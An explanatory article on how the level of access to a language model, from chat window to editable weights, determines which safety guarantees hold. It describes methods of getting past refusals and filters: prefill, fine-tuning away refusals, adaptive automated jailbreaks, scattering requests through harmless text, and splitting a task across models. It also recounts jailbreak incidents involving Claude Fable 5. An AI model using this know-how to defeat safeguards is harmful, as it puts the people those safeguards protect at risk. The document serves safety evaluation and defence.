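# How the level of access to an AI model changes which safety guarantees hold

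## What it means to have access to a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some writing, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. What a model does depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. A large model has billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and also change it.

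Access to a language model means what a person can see and change in the model's computation. Most people get a text box. Some of the developer's staff can see and change everything, and auditors, outside researchers and paying customers usually get something in between. These differences matter for safety because developers put protections at particular points in the computation. They train the model to refuse certain requests, which puts that protection in the weights. They also run filters, which are separate programs that screen text on its way in or out. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own computer gets the trained refusals, as long as the weights aren't changed, but not the filters.

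### One prompt, from text to text

When a user sends a language model the prompt "The capital of France is", software first splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the model's fixed vocabulary. This prompt might become five tokens. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers from a lookup table and does the rest of its computation on those lists.

The lists pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats each list as a running total. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step transforms each token's list separately, and both add their results to the total. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations for this text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026)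 examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. In a model of that size, five tokens yield 655,360 activations, counting only the totals at the end of each layer.

Attention runs in one direction, from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the list at the last token can draw on the whole prompt. The model multiplies that list by one final matrix of weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the probabilities for the next token are

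$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

where $h_L$ is the list after the last layer, LN is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the final matrix. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

Suppose there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "a" and 2 for "Lyon". Softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 84, 11 and 4 percent. In the sampling step, the program draws one token at random using those probabilities. The temperature setting divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises "Paris" to 98 percent, while temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Reasoning models use the same loop to write out their reasoning before they answer,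 and the company may withhold that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers using that model receive the reasoning by default as blocks with no text in them.

When a company runs the model on its own servers, its engineers can see and change every stage. The table compares one of the company's customers with a user who runs a private copy.

| Stage | Customer of a hosted model | User running a private copy |
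| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Writes a message; the company may screen it and add instructions of its own | Writes everything |
| Activations | Normally sees and changes none | Can record or overwrite any of them |
| Logits and probabilities | Sees the top few at most; can adjust some on certain services | Sees and changes all of them |
| Sampling | Has a few settings, or none | Chooses any rule |
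| Answer | Receives what the company's filters let through | Receives everything |
| Weights | Never sees them; can change them only if the company sells fine-tuning | Reads, edits and copies them |

Training involves one more quantity, the gradient. It measures how much some output would change if a number in the computation changed slightly; Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient with respect to the input as the model's sensitivity to each part of that input. To compute it, a program works backward from the output through the layers, using the weights and the activations. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, uses the gradient with respect to the weights. For each example the program computes a loss $L$, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the desired next token. It then moves every weight $w$ a small step in the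 direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The factor $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Many such steps can alter a model's style, its skills or its readiness to refuse.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing the original weights and training only a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with 4,096 rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $r$ is 8, the thin matrices together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as $W$. People who could never have trained the model themselves can therefore fine-tune it, and they can share the correction as a small file for others to add to their own copies.

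### The levels, from a chat window to the weights

In a chat window, a person types a message and reads an answer. The company chooses the hidden instructions, the sampling settings and the filters. The person can change only the wording of the request, but can usually reword it many times.

Programmers normally reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it requests. They can write the standing instructions that a chat user never sees, and may also be able to control sampling. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its API, lists a temperature between 0 and 2 and a bias between −100 and 100 that programmers can add to any token's logit. In the example above, a bias of −100 on "Paris" would leave "a" with 73 percent and "Lyon" with 27. Some interfaces have also offered prefill, where the programmer writes the opening words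 of the model's answer and the model continues from there. A refusal would often appear in those opening words.

The same OpenAI page describes an option to return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities. Someone who sees only text must sample thousands of answers to estimate the chance of a token that appears once in a thousand tries, but someone with these probabilities can read it from a single query if the token is among those returned. They can also see whether a small change to the prompt made a token more or less likely, even when the visible answer stayed the same. Access to all the logits provides this information even for tokens that the model would almost never produce, and it can reveal details of the model's design.

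When a provider offers fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples, the provider trains a variant of the model on them, and the customer queries that variant. The change applies to every later prompt without any special wording. Access to activations can reveal information that never appears in the answer. Access to gradients shows which small changes to the input would make a given output more likely, so the user doesn't have to find them by trial and error.

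Someone who holds the weights has all of this access and can use the model without going through the company. Nobody else logs their queries, limits the number of queries or closes their account, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Commercial services have lately withdrawn several of the middle levels of access. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the temperature and token-probability settings whenever a model's reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, although it can in other models in the family. Anthropic stopped accepting non-default temperatures with Claude Opus 4.7, and on the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 it also rejects any request that contains a prefill. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. The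 companies do not always give a reason, but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* cites protection against distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's outputs, for a related restriction on editing the conversation around a model's past reasoning. Ordinary customers of these two companies who want more than text increasingly have to use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download.

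### Where the order breaks down

One kind of access is strictly stronger than another if it lets someone reproduce everything the weaker kind offers. By that test, access to the weights is the strongest kind. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, apply the test to a shorter list of access types. Anyone with the weights can compute the token probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities knows more than someone who sees only answers. They compare an auditor who can only query a model to one who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to one who can also inspect every component.

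Intermediate levels of access can't always be ranked, because each may allow something the other doesn't. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider changes its weights without seeing them, and may get back only text. A researcher with a read-only tool for activations sees far more of the model's interior but can't change any of it. Similarly, OpenAI's bias setting lets a customer add to a logit without knowing its value. A description of access therefore needs to specify, for each quantity in the computation, whether a person can read it and whether they can write to it.

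The usual vocabulary for model access has three main terms, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adopted from software testing. Black-box access means seeing only outputs. Grey-box access means seeing some internals, such as token probabilities. White-box access means seeing and changing everything, including activations, gradients and weights. Fine-tuning through a provider fits none of these well, and papers classify it differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and reserves white-box access for people who can also define the loss that training minimises. Either choice is defensible, but as a result the term "grey-box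 access" alone doesn't establish whether someone could retrain the model.

"Black-box" is also ambiguous, because it specifies what a user can see but not which system they are querying. Charnock and colleagues include under the term the ability to switch off the filters and to query a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. An evaluator with those permissions and a member of the public both see only text, but they are testing very different systems. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" for access that lets a person run any analysis on the model through the company's servers but not copy the weights. This is nearly as useful for research as having the weights, and much safer for the company because it can still end the access.

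### Information, time and filters

A person can have all of a model's weights and still know almost nothing about how it was made. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's internal test results. Neither this information nor access to the model can replace the other. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because the outcome also depends on the rest of the training process. The trained model, in turn, contains no record of why its developers made the choices they did, which matters because much of US law considers intent.

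Evaluators need time as well as access. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short window, because an evaluator who sees token probabilities needs fewer samples for a precise estimate.

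Filters and detectors are programs separate from the model, so access to them also comes in levels. When a filter on Claude Opus 5.5 blocks a request, the customer receives a refusal notice that names the policy area. OpenAI's interface can, on request, return a moderation model's scores for both the prompt and the answer. An evaluator might test a filter directly, apart from the model it protects. Access also varies for watermarks, which are statistical patterns in generated text that a detector can recognise with a secret key. A person may be able to submit text to the detector without having the key, and someone who has the model's weights may be unable to use the detector.

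### Who holds access

Most of those with access to a model are customers, and many of these are downstream developers, who build products on a model that another company trained. These developers usually have more access than their own users. A provider may not know who those users are, so Anthropic's *Release notes* for October 2026 introduce profiles that let a reseller identify the end customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict that customer without cutting off the reseller. A customer's identity can also determine which models it may use. For example, only organisations that Anthropic has verified may use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2.

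Auditors check a system against some standard. Cen and Alur divide them into internal auditors, who belong to the organisation being audited; external auditors, whom it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. A third-party auditor who works without the company's knowledge may have no more access than any other customer. Academic researchers often work on open-weight models, which they can inspect and change freely, but their results may not carry over to commercial models.

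Attackers differ from these people in their aims and can have any level of access. One may pay for an ordinary account, another may download an open-weight model, and a third may steal a company's private weights. An attacker can also be someone with legitimate access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who is given a helpful-only model for testing and uses it to help carry out a cyberattack.

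## What a safety guarantee says, and against whom

Refusal training may stop a member of the public from getting a model's help with a cyberattack, but it doesn't stop an evaluator who has the helpful-only version. Whether a safeguard works depends on who is trying to get past it and what access and resources they have. In draft guidance, NIST, the US standards agency, similarly attributes misuse risk to malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints as well as to the model.

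Cryptographers have long defined security against a specified kind of attacker. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) defines each kind of security by pairing a security goal with an attack model, which specifies what the attacker can do. Two goals and three attack models give six definitions, and an encryption scheme can meet some of them while failing others.

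### The five parts

Claims about language models need more detail than that, because hardly any safeguard resists unlimited effort and few work every time. A safety guarantee for a language model has five parts:

1. The property, which is what must stay true, in terms that someone could check.
2. The access, which is what the attacker can read and change.
3. The budget, which covers queries, computing power, data and skill.
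4. The failure rate, which is how often the property may fail.
5. The grounds for believing it, which are either a proof or a record of failed attempts to break it.

A failure rate means little unless we know how many attempts an attacker can make. If a filter misses 1 percent of attempts, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

Here are three common claims in this form, with invented figures.

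| Loose claim | Property | Access | Budget | Failure rate | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The model refuses" | Answers give no usable help with 200 listed requests | Chat window, with filters on | 40 hours of a non-expert's time | At most 2 of the 200 requests | Paid testers spent that long and failed |
| "The knowledge was removed" | Exam score stays within 5 points of a model that never saw the data | Weights, including fine-tuning | 500 training steps on 1,000 relevant documents | At most 1 training run in 20 | Testers tried several training methods and failed |
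| "The text is marked" | Detector recognises passages of 300 tokens or more | Finished text only, without the key | Rewording a fifth of the words | Misses at most 5 percent of marked passages | Tests on edited text |

The third claim also needs a limit on false alarms, since a detector that flagged everything would never miss a marked passage.

The claim that knowledge has been removed from a model is the easiest to overstate, because it can look true when an attacker can only send the model text, yet be false when the attacker has the weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested a model after unlearning, the training that should make it behave as if it had never seen certain biology data. It answered 26 percent of the test questions correctly, about what guessing would give. The best of five attacks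 on its input raised this to 28 percent, and the best of six attacks on its activations or weights raised it to 66 percent.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommend that developers first turn a usage rule, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that safeguards prevent such attacks. Developers should also name the threat actors and state their own assumptions, then document the evidence. The principles do not cover security against model theft, so a developer could follow all of them and still have no guarantee that applies after a leak.

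Leaving out the attacker also makes results impossible to compare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models or objectives. If attackers who can only type messages succeed 5 percent of the time against one model, and attackers who can retrain another succeed 20 percent of the time, those rates don't show that the first model is safer.

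### When one guarantee implies another

A guarantee that holds against wider access also holds against any narrower access it contains, provided the property, budget and failure rate stay the same. Let $S$ be the set of attacks that someone could carry out with a given access and budget, and let $h(a)$ be the harm that attack $a$ achieves. If every attack in the narrow set also belongs to the wide one, then

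$$\max_{a \in S_{\text{narrow}}} h(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S_{\text{wide}}} h(a)$$

The reverse never follows, because the wide set may include a worse attack.

Wider access includes narrower access only if its holder has the resources to reproduce what the narrower kind offers. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years. If the board has the code, it can answer its own queries about any patient by running the program. That takes little compute, but running a large language model can require expensive hardware, and someone who has stolen the weights but can't afford to run them has less practical access than a chat customer.

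Few guarantees hold at the widest level, but some privacy guarantees do. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents an open-weight model with a billion weights whose developers trained it entirely with differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the result. If $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one example, $M$ is the training procedure and $S$ is now any set of possible trained models, then

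$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, training without the example would have produced nearly the same distribution of weights. Because the limit applies to the weights, it also protects against people who see only probabilities or text, and fine-tuning the model on unrelated data can't get around it. But the limit covers individual examples, so the model can still learn a fact that appears in thousands of documents. This makes differential privacy a poor tool for removing knowledge such as how to make a weapon.

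The containment rule doesn't apply when neither kind of access contains the other, as with the fine-tuning customer and the researcher who can only read activations. Each might uncover knowledge that the other misses, the customer by restoring it through training and the researcher by finding traces of it in the activations. A developer who offers both kinds of access has to test both. Even if the model passes both tests, it may not be safe against someone with both kinds of access, who could use the activations to decide what to train.

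The rule also doesn't apply when the two guarantees cover different properties. Bellare and colleagues consider secrecy and non-malleability, which means that an attacker can't turn one encrypted message into another with related contents, for instance by adding 1 to a hidden number. They prove that secrecy against an attacker who was earlier able to get other messages decrypted does not imply non-malleability, even against an attacker who never had that help. Nor does non-malleability against the weaker attacker imply secrecy against the stronger one. Similarly, a model that has permanently lost its knowledge of biology may still be easy to prompt into writing malware.

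### Where a safeguard lives

A useful question about any safeguard is whether the person it is meant to stop controls the computation it depends on. *ConfGuard* (2026), which proposes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance, states the standard assumption in computer security that the monitor must be out of the attacker's reach "or it protects nothing".

Some safeguards sit outside the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company with one filter that screens requests and another that checks each request together with the answer. The company bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and checks identities so that banned users can't easily return. All of these safeguards run on the company's computers. A customer may find wording that the filters miss, but can't switch the filters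 off, whereas someone running a private copy of the model can.

Other safeguards act during sampling. Some watermarks, for example, slightly change which tokens the program picks. A user running a private copy can leave the watermark out, and anyone can edit the text afterwards.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, and anyone who holds a copy of the weights can undo it. A chat user can't edit the weights and has to find a prompt that doesn't trigger a refusal. A fine-tuning customer can train the model to stop refusing, although the provider may screen the training examples.

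A developer can also try to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the weights. The attacker then has no computation to switch off, and control of the weights is much less useful. The attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which could mean pasting a textbook chapter into a chat window or, with access to the weights, collecting documents and training the model on them. Missing knowledge is therefore the only one of these four kinds of safeguard that can remain a serious obstacle to someone who controls everything. The size of the obstacle depends on how hard the knowledge is to find elsewhere.

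### Two models with the same answers

Suppose two models, A and B, give the same refusal to every question about some dangerous subject. Model A learned the subject and then learned to refuse. Model B's developer removed every document on the subject from the training data, then taught the model the same refusal. Nobody can tell the models apart by talking to them, because their answers match on every prompt.

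Token probabilities might distinguish model A from model B, because A may still give correct technical terms a higher probability than B does, even if neither model ever outputs them. Someone who can record activations can train a small classifier to predict the correct answers from them. If this works for A and fails for B, A probably still has the knowledge, though a failure alone wouldn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Someone who can fine-tune both models can train each on the same few examples from the subject and see which learns faster.

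Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a version of this experiment with Korean as the forbidden subject. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on only the English. They then trained the first model to imitate the second's output probabilities in both languages until the two were almost the same. This is a stricter test than matching answers in chat, and even someone who could see all the logits would have little evidence to distinguish the models. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the one originally trained on Korean learned it much faster.

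Imitation might have made the model quicker to learn, so Lee and colleagues trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated. The earlier model's advantage must therefore have come from what its original training left in the weights. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when the forbidden subject was multiplication and division.

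The difference between A and B has no practical effect as long as the developer keeps both on its own servers and sells only text, but it matters a great deal if the weights leak. A thief with A needs to remove a learned behavior, while a thief with B needs the documents, the computing power to train on them and enough expertise to tell whether the model has learned the subject correctly. A well-equipped laboratory might have all three, but an amateur who wanted the model as a substitute for expertise would not.

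### What testing can establish

Most guarantees about language models rest on failed attacks, which the containment inequality shows to be weak evidence. Testers try only a subset of the possible attacks, so the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, which may be far worse. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so testers can't try them all. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that if a model misbehaves only on rare inputs, a tester with too few queries can't reliably estimate the risk from its answers. A proof of safety would cover every attack, but only under the proof's assumptions.

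One response is to build in a safety margin by giving testers more access than attackers will have. Che and colleagues tried this on 65 models that had gone through unlearning. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five attacks on the input. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a separate set of private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. The exceptions don't contradict the containment rule, because the rule concerns the best possible attack at each level of access and the study tried only two fine-tuning attacks. The method is usually cautious, and it can be too cautious, because a model that fails under fine-tuning may be safe enough when attackers can only chat with it.

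### Guarantees stated as a cost

A claim about how much effort it takes to break a safeguard can be true, and people rely on such claims all the time. But no real safeguard deserves the word "guarantee" if the word means that nobody can ever break it. Testers keep finding ways around refusals, and Che and colleagues could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

The US Department of Defense Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets* lists government-approved cabinets by how long they resist a break-in. A Class 5 cabinet resists 20 hours of surreptitious entry, 30 minutes of covert entry and 10 minutes of forced entry. The owner can use these times to decide how often a guard should check the cabinet. A Class 6 cabinet has the same surreptitious and covert ratings but no forced-entry requirement, so it doesn't suit a buyer who is worried about forced entry.

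Cryptography also relies on the work an attack requires. NIST's glossary defines *security strength* as the amount of work needed to break a system. A strength of $S$ bits means roughly $2^S$ operations. NIST no longer considers 80 bits, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, enough.

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could make such a claim about a chatbot. The developer pays a red team, testers who play the attackers, to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many requests each member fulfils over time. When a member does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account. The attacker in this example has less than $30,000 and little relevant experience. The developer then estimates how long such people would persist, and whether the delay would keep the expected harm below a threshold.

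Suppose an attack would take three weeks with an unprotected model, and the safeguards add another three. If half the attackers would give up after four weeks and the rest after twelve, the safeguards halve the number who succeed, even though every safeguard can be broken. The estimate depends heavily on how long attackers would persist, which is much harder to measure than how long the red team took.

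An attack can also take much less effort after the first success. If someone publishes a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, the next person doesn't have to spend weeks finding one. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example therefore keeps testing after release, updates its model and filters every 24 hours, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice. It can do this because it still runs the model. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can remove a safeguard and upload the altered copy, and everyone else only has to download it.

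## How refusal fares from a chat window to editable weights

Refusal is the safeguard most chatbot users have encountered. The model declines, in its own answer, to do something it could have done. Two other things can look the same from a chat window. A model that never learned a subject can't help with it and may give a similar apology. A filter can also block a request before it reaches the model, or cut an answer off partway, without the model declining anything.

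According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, when a question triggers the cybersecurity filter, the service usually sends it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The user then gets that model's answer, which may be useful.

In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic relied on the distinction between refusals and filters in its reply. The company said that Pliny had got past the model's conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but that the separate filters kept working. It added that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5.

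### How models learn to refuse

Developers teach refusal after the main training, when the model can already continue almost any text. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with refusals, and each training step raises the probability of the refusal's tokens. In preference training, they supply a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and raise the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer. Neither method deletes what the model learned earlier. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes are therefore often just removing its refusals rather than teaching it anything new.

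The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training can make a harmful answer unlikely by shrinking any of these factors, and the first few are the easiest to shrink. Even before safety training, a model whose answer starts with "I cannot" will tend to continue with a refusal, because such sentences usually continue that way. Training therefore has to do little more than make that opening likely. Since nearly all the refusals in the training data start at the first word, the model is hardly trained to stop partway through a harmful answer.

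Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They took harmful answers and, at each position, compared the probabilities from a chat model with those from the base model it had started as. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree:

$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

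Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $t$. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues also made base models look far safer by supplying the first words of a refusal. They made refusal reach deeper into an answer by training on answers that begin harmfully and then break off, so the shallowness comes from how developers train language models and isn't a fixed property of them.

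### Asking again

Someone in a chat window can reword a request and try again as often as the company allows, but published refusal rates mostly describe a single try. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful requests through the API with no standing instructions, and to 99.53 percent in the company's chat app, which adds its own instructions. Anthropic ran both tests without its production filters. The weights were the same, but the failure rate was about eleven times higher through the API, where the customer controls the standing instructions. The grading was strict, and many of the failed answers discouraged the activity but gave too much procedural detail.

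Neither percentage measures how often a persistent user would succeed. Suppose refusal fails 5 percent of the time. If it always fails on the same 5 percent of requests and never on the rest, repeating a request 50 times gains the user nothing. If every try at any request has an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real models probably fall between these extremes, and real attackers learn from each answer.

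Adapting to a model's answers seems to matter more than the number of tries. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and had three other models vote on whether each apparent success was real. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly worked any more. Most successes came from attacks that adapted each attempt to the last answer. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute work similarly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, after a refusal, they sent thousands of automated prompts until the model gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT.

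Six hours is a long time by past standards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of that team, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in half a year, although the team still broke every system it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the gains to engineering effort, and much of that effort has gone into safeguards around the model.

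### Filters, logs and bans

A filter gives the attacker a second barrier to get past. If the model complies with 5 percent of harmful requests, the filter misses 1 percent of them, and the two fail independently, 1 in 2,000 harmful requests gets through. Their failures often aren't independent, because disguising a request to get it past one may also get it past the other.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic built filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version judged the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model write its answer in terms that made sense only beside the prompt. The new version scores the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Its first stage is a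 probe, a weighted sum of the model's own activations turned into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top}\phi_t + b)$$

where $\phi_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe costs almost nothing to run, since the model computes those activations anyway. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, a small language model trained for the purpose, and the system blends the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the small model overlapped less than those of two separate language models.

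Paid testers attacked each version. A break counted as high-risk if a single method drew answers to more than five of eight target questions and each answer had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
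| Answer scored with prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The later version certainly uses less compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. At the earlier version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk breaks, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The testers' pay and target questions also changed over the course of the testing. No single method from the paid programme got the two-stage system, tested without the probe, to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system (methods that work on most requests in a field), using substantial effort and automated tools.

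Disguising a request to get past a filter can make the model's answer less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions plainly, it answered 74 percent correctly. Under two attacks of the kind that beat the old filters, it answered only 32 and 49 percent correctly. An attacker who gets an answer this way may get a wrong one, and a novice won't be able to tell.

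Anthropic put similar filters around Fable 5 to stop cyberattacks. In its own tests, an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns and could rewind after a block completed 73 percent of a set of hacking tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. In a public contest on a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards, only two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, each on just one task. Contestants had no API access and couldn't rewind a blocked conversation, so the contest is weak evidence of what a skilled team with better tools could do. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions to Fable 5 within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a whole one.

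The September tests of Fable 5.1 showed a different limit. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot recognise a purpose that the user has spread over many. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker that got useful information on only 2 of 200 questions. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on tasks that required a working exploit and never got one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did finish an exploit by asking Fable 5.1 for innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done the same without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to what an attacker could already do.

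Logs are better suited to that problem. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes as costly but necessary for investigating jailbreaks. Bans then force attackers to use more accounts to find a jailbreak. For example, if a filter flags one attempt in ten and the company closes an account after 20 flags, each account lasts about 200 attempts. An attacker who needs 2,000 attempts to find a working method would therefore need about ten accounts. An attacker who can develop the method on an unmonitored model needs fewer.

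### The dispute over Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control on particular AI models.

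Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so Fable 5's safeguards mattered a great deal. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave it only to trusted partners. The public could use Fable 5 because training, filters and monitoring were supposed to prevent users from accessing those abilities.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. The Next Web connects the order with Pliny's post, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, whose account Willison (2026) relays, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but fixed the code when the researchers asked it to do that instead. They then turned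 the results by hand into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris thought it absurd to call this a jailbreak, and Willison agreed, since coding models are meant to fix bugs.

Anthropic gave the same material to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders with the report could check it because the other models were publicly available.

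The two sides seem to have been arguing about different guarantees. Fable 5 did not reliably block this kind of work when a user reworded the request. But the Amazon report didn't show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models, which is what Anthropic had aimed to prevent. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and the reworded requests that got through fell within that margin.

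The government's worry was still reasonable. A rewording that gets past the margin may be a first step towards one that gets past every safeguard, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. But nobody has published evidence that the Amazon researchers were close to one, and recalling a product from everyone over this finding looks disproportionate.

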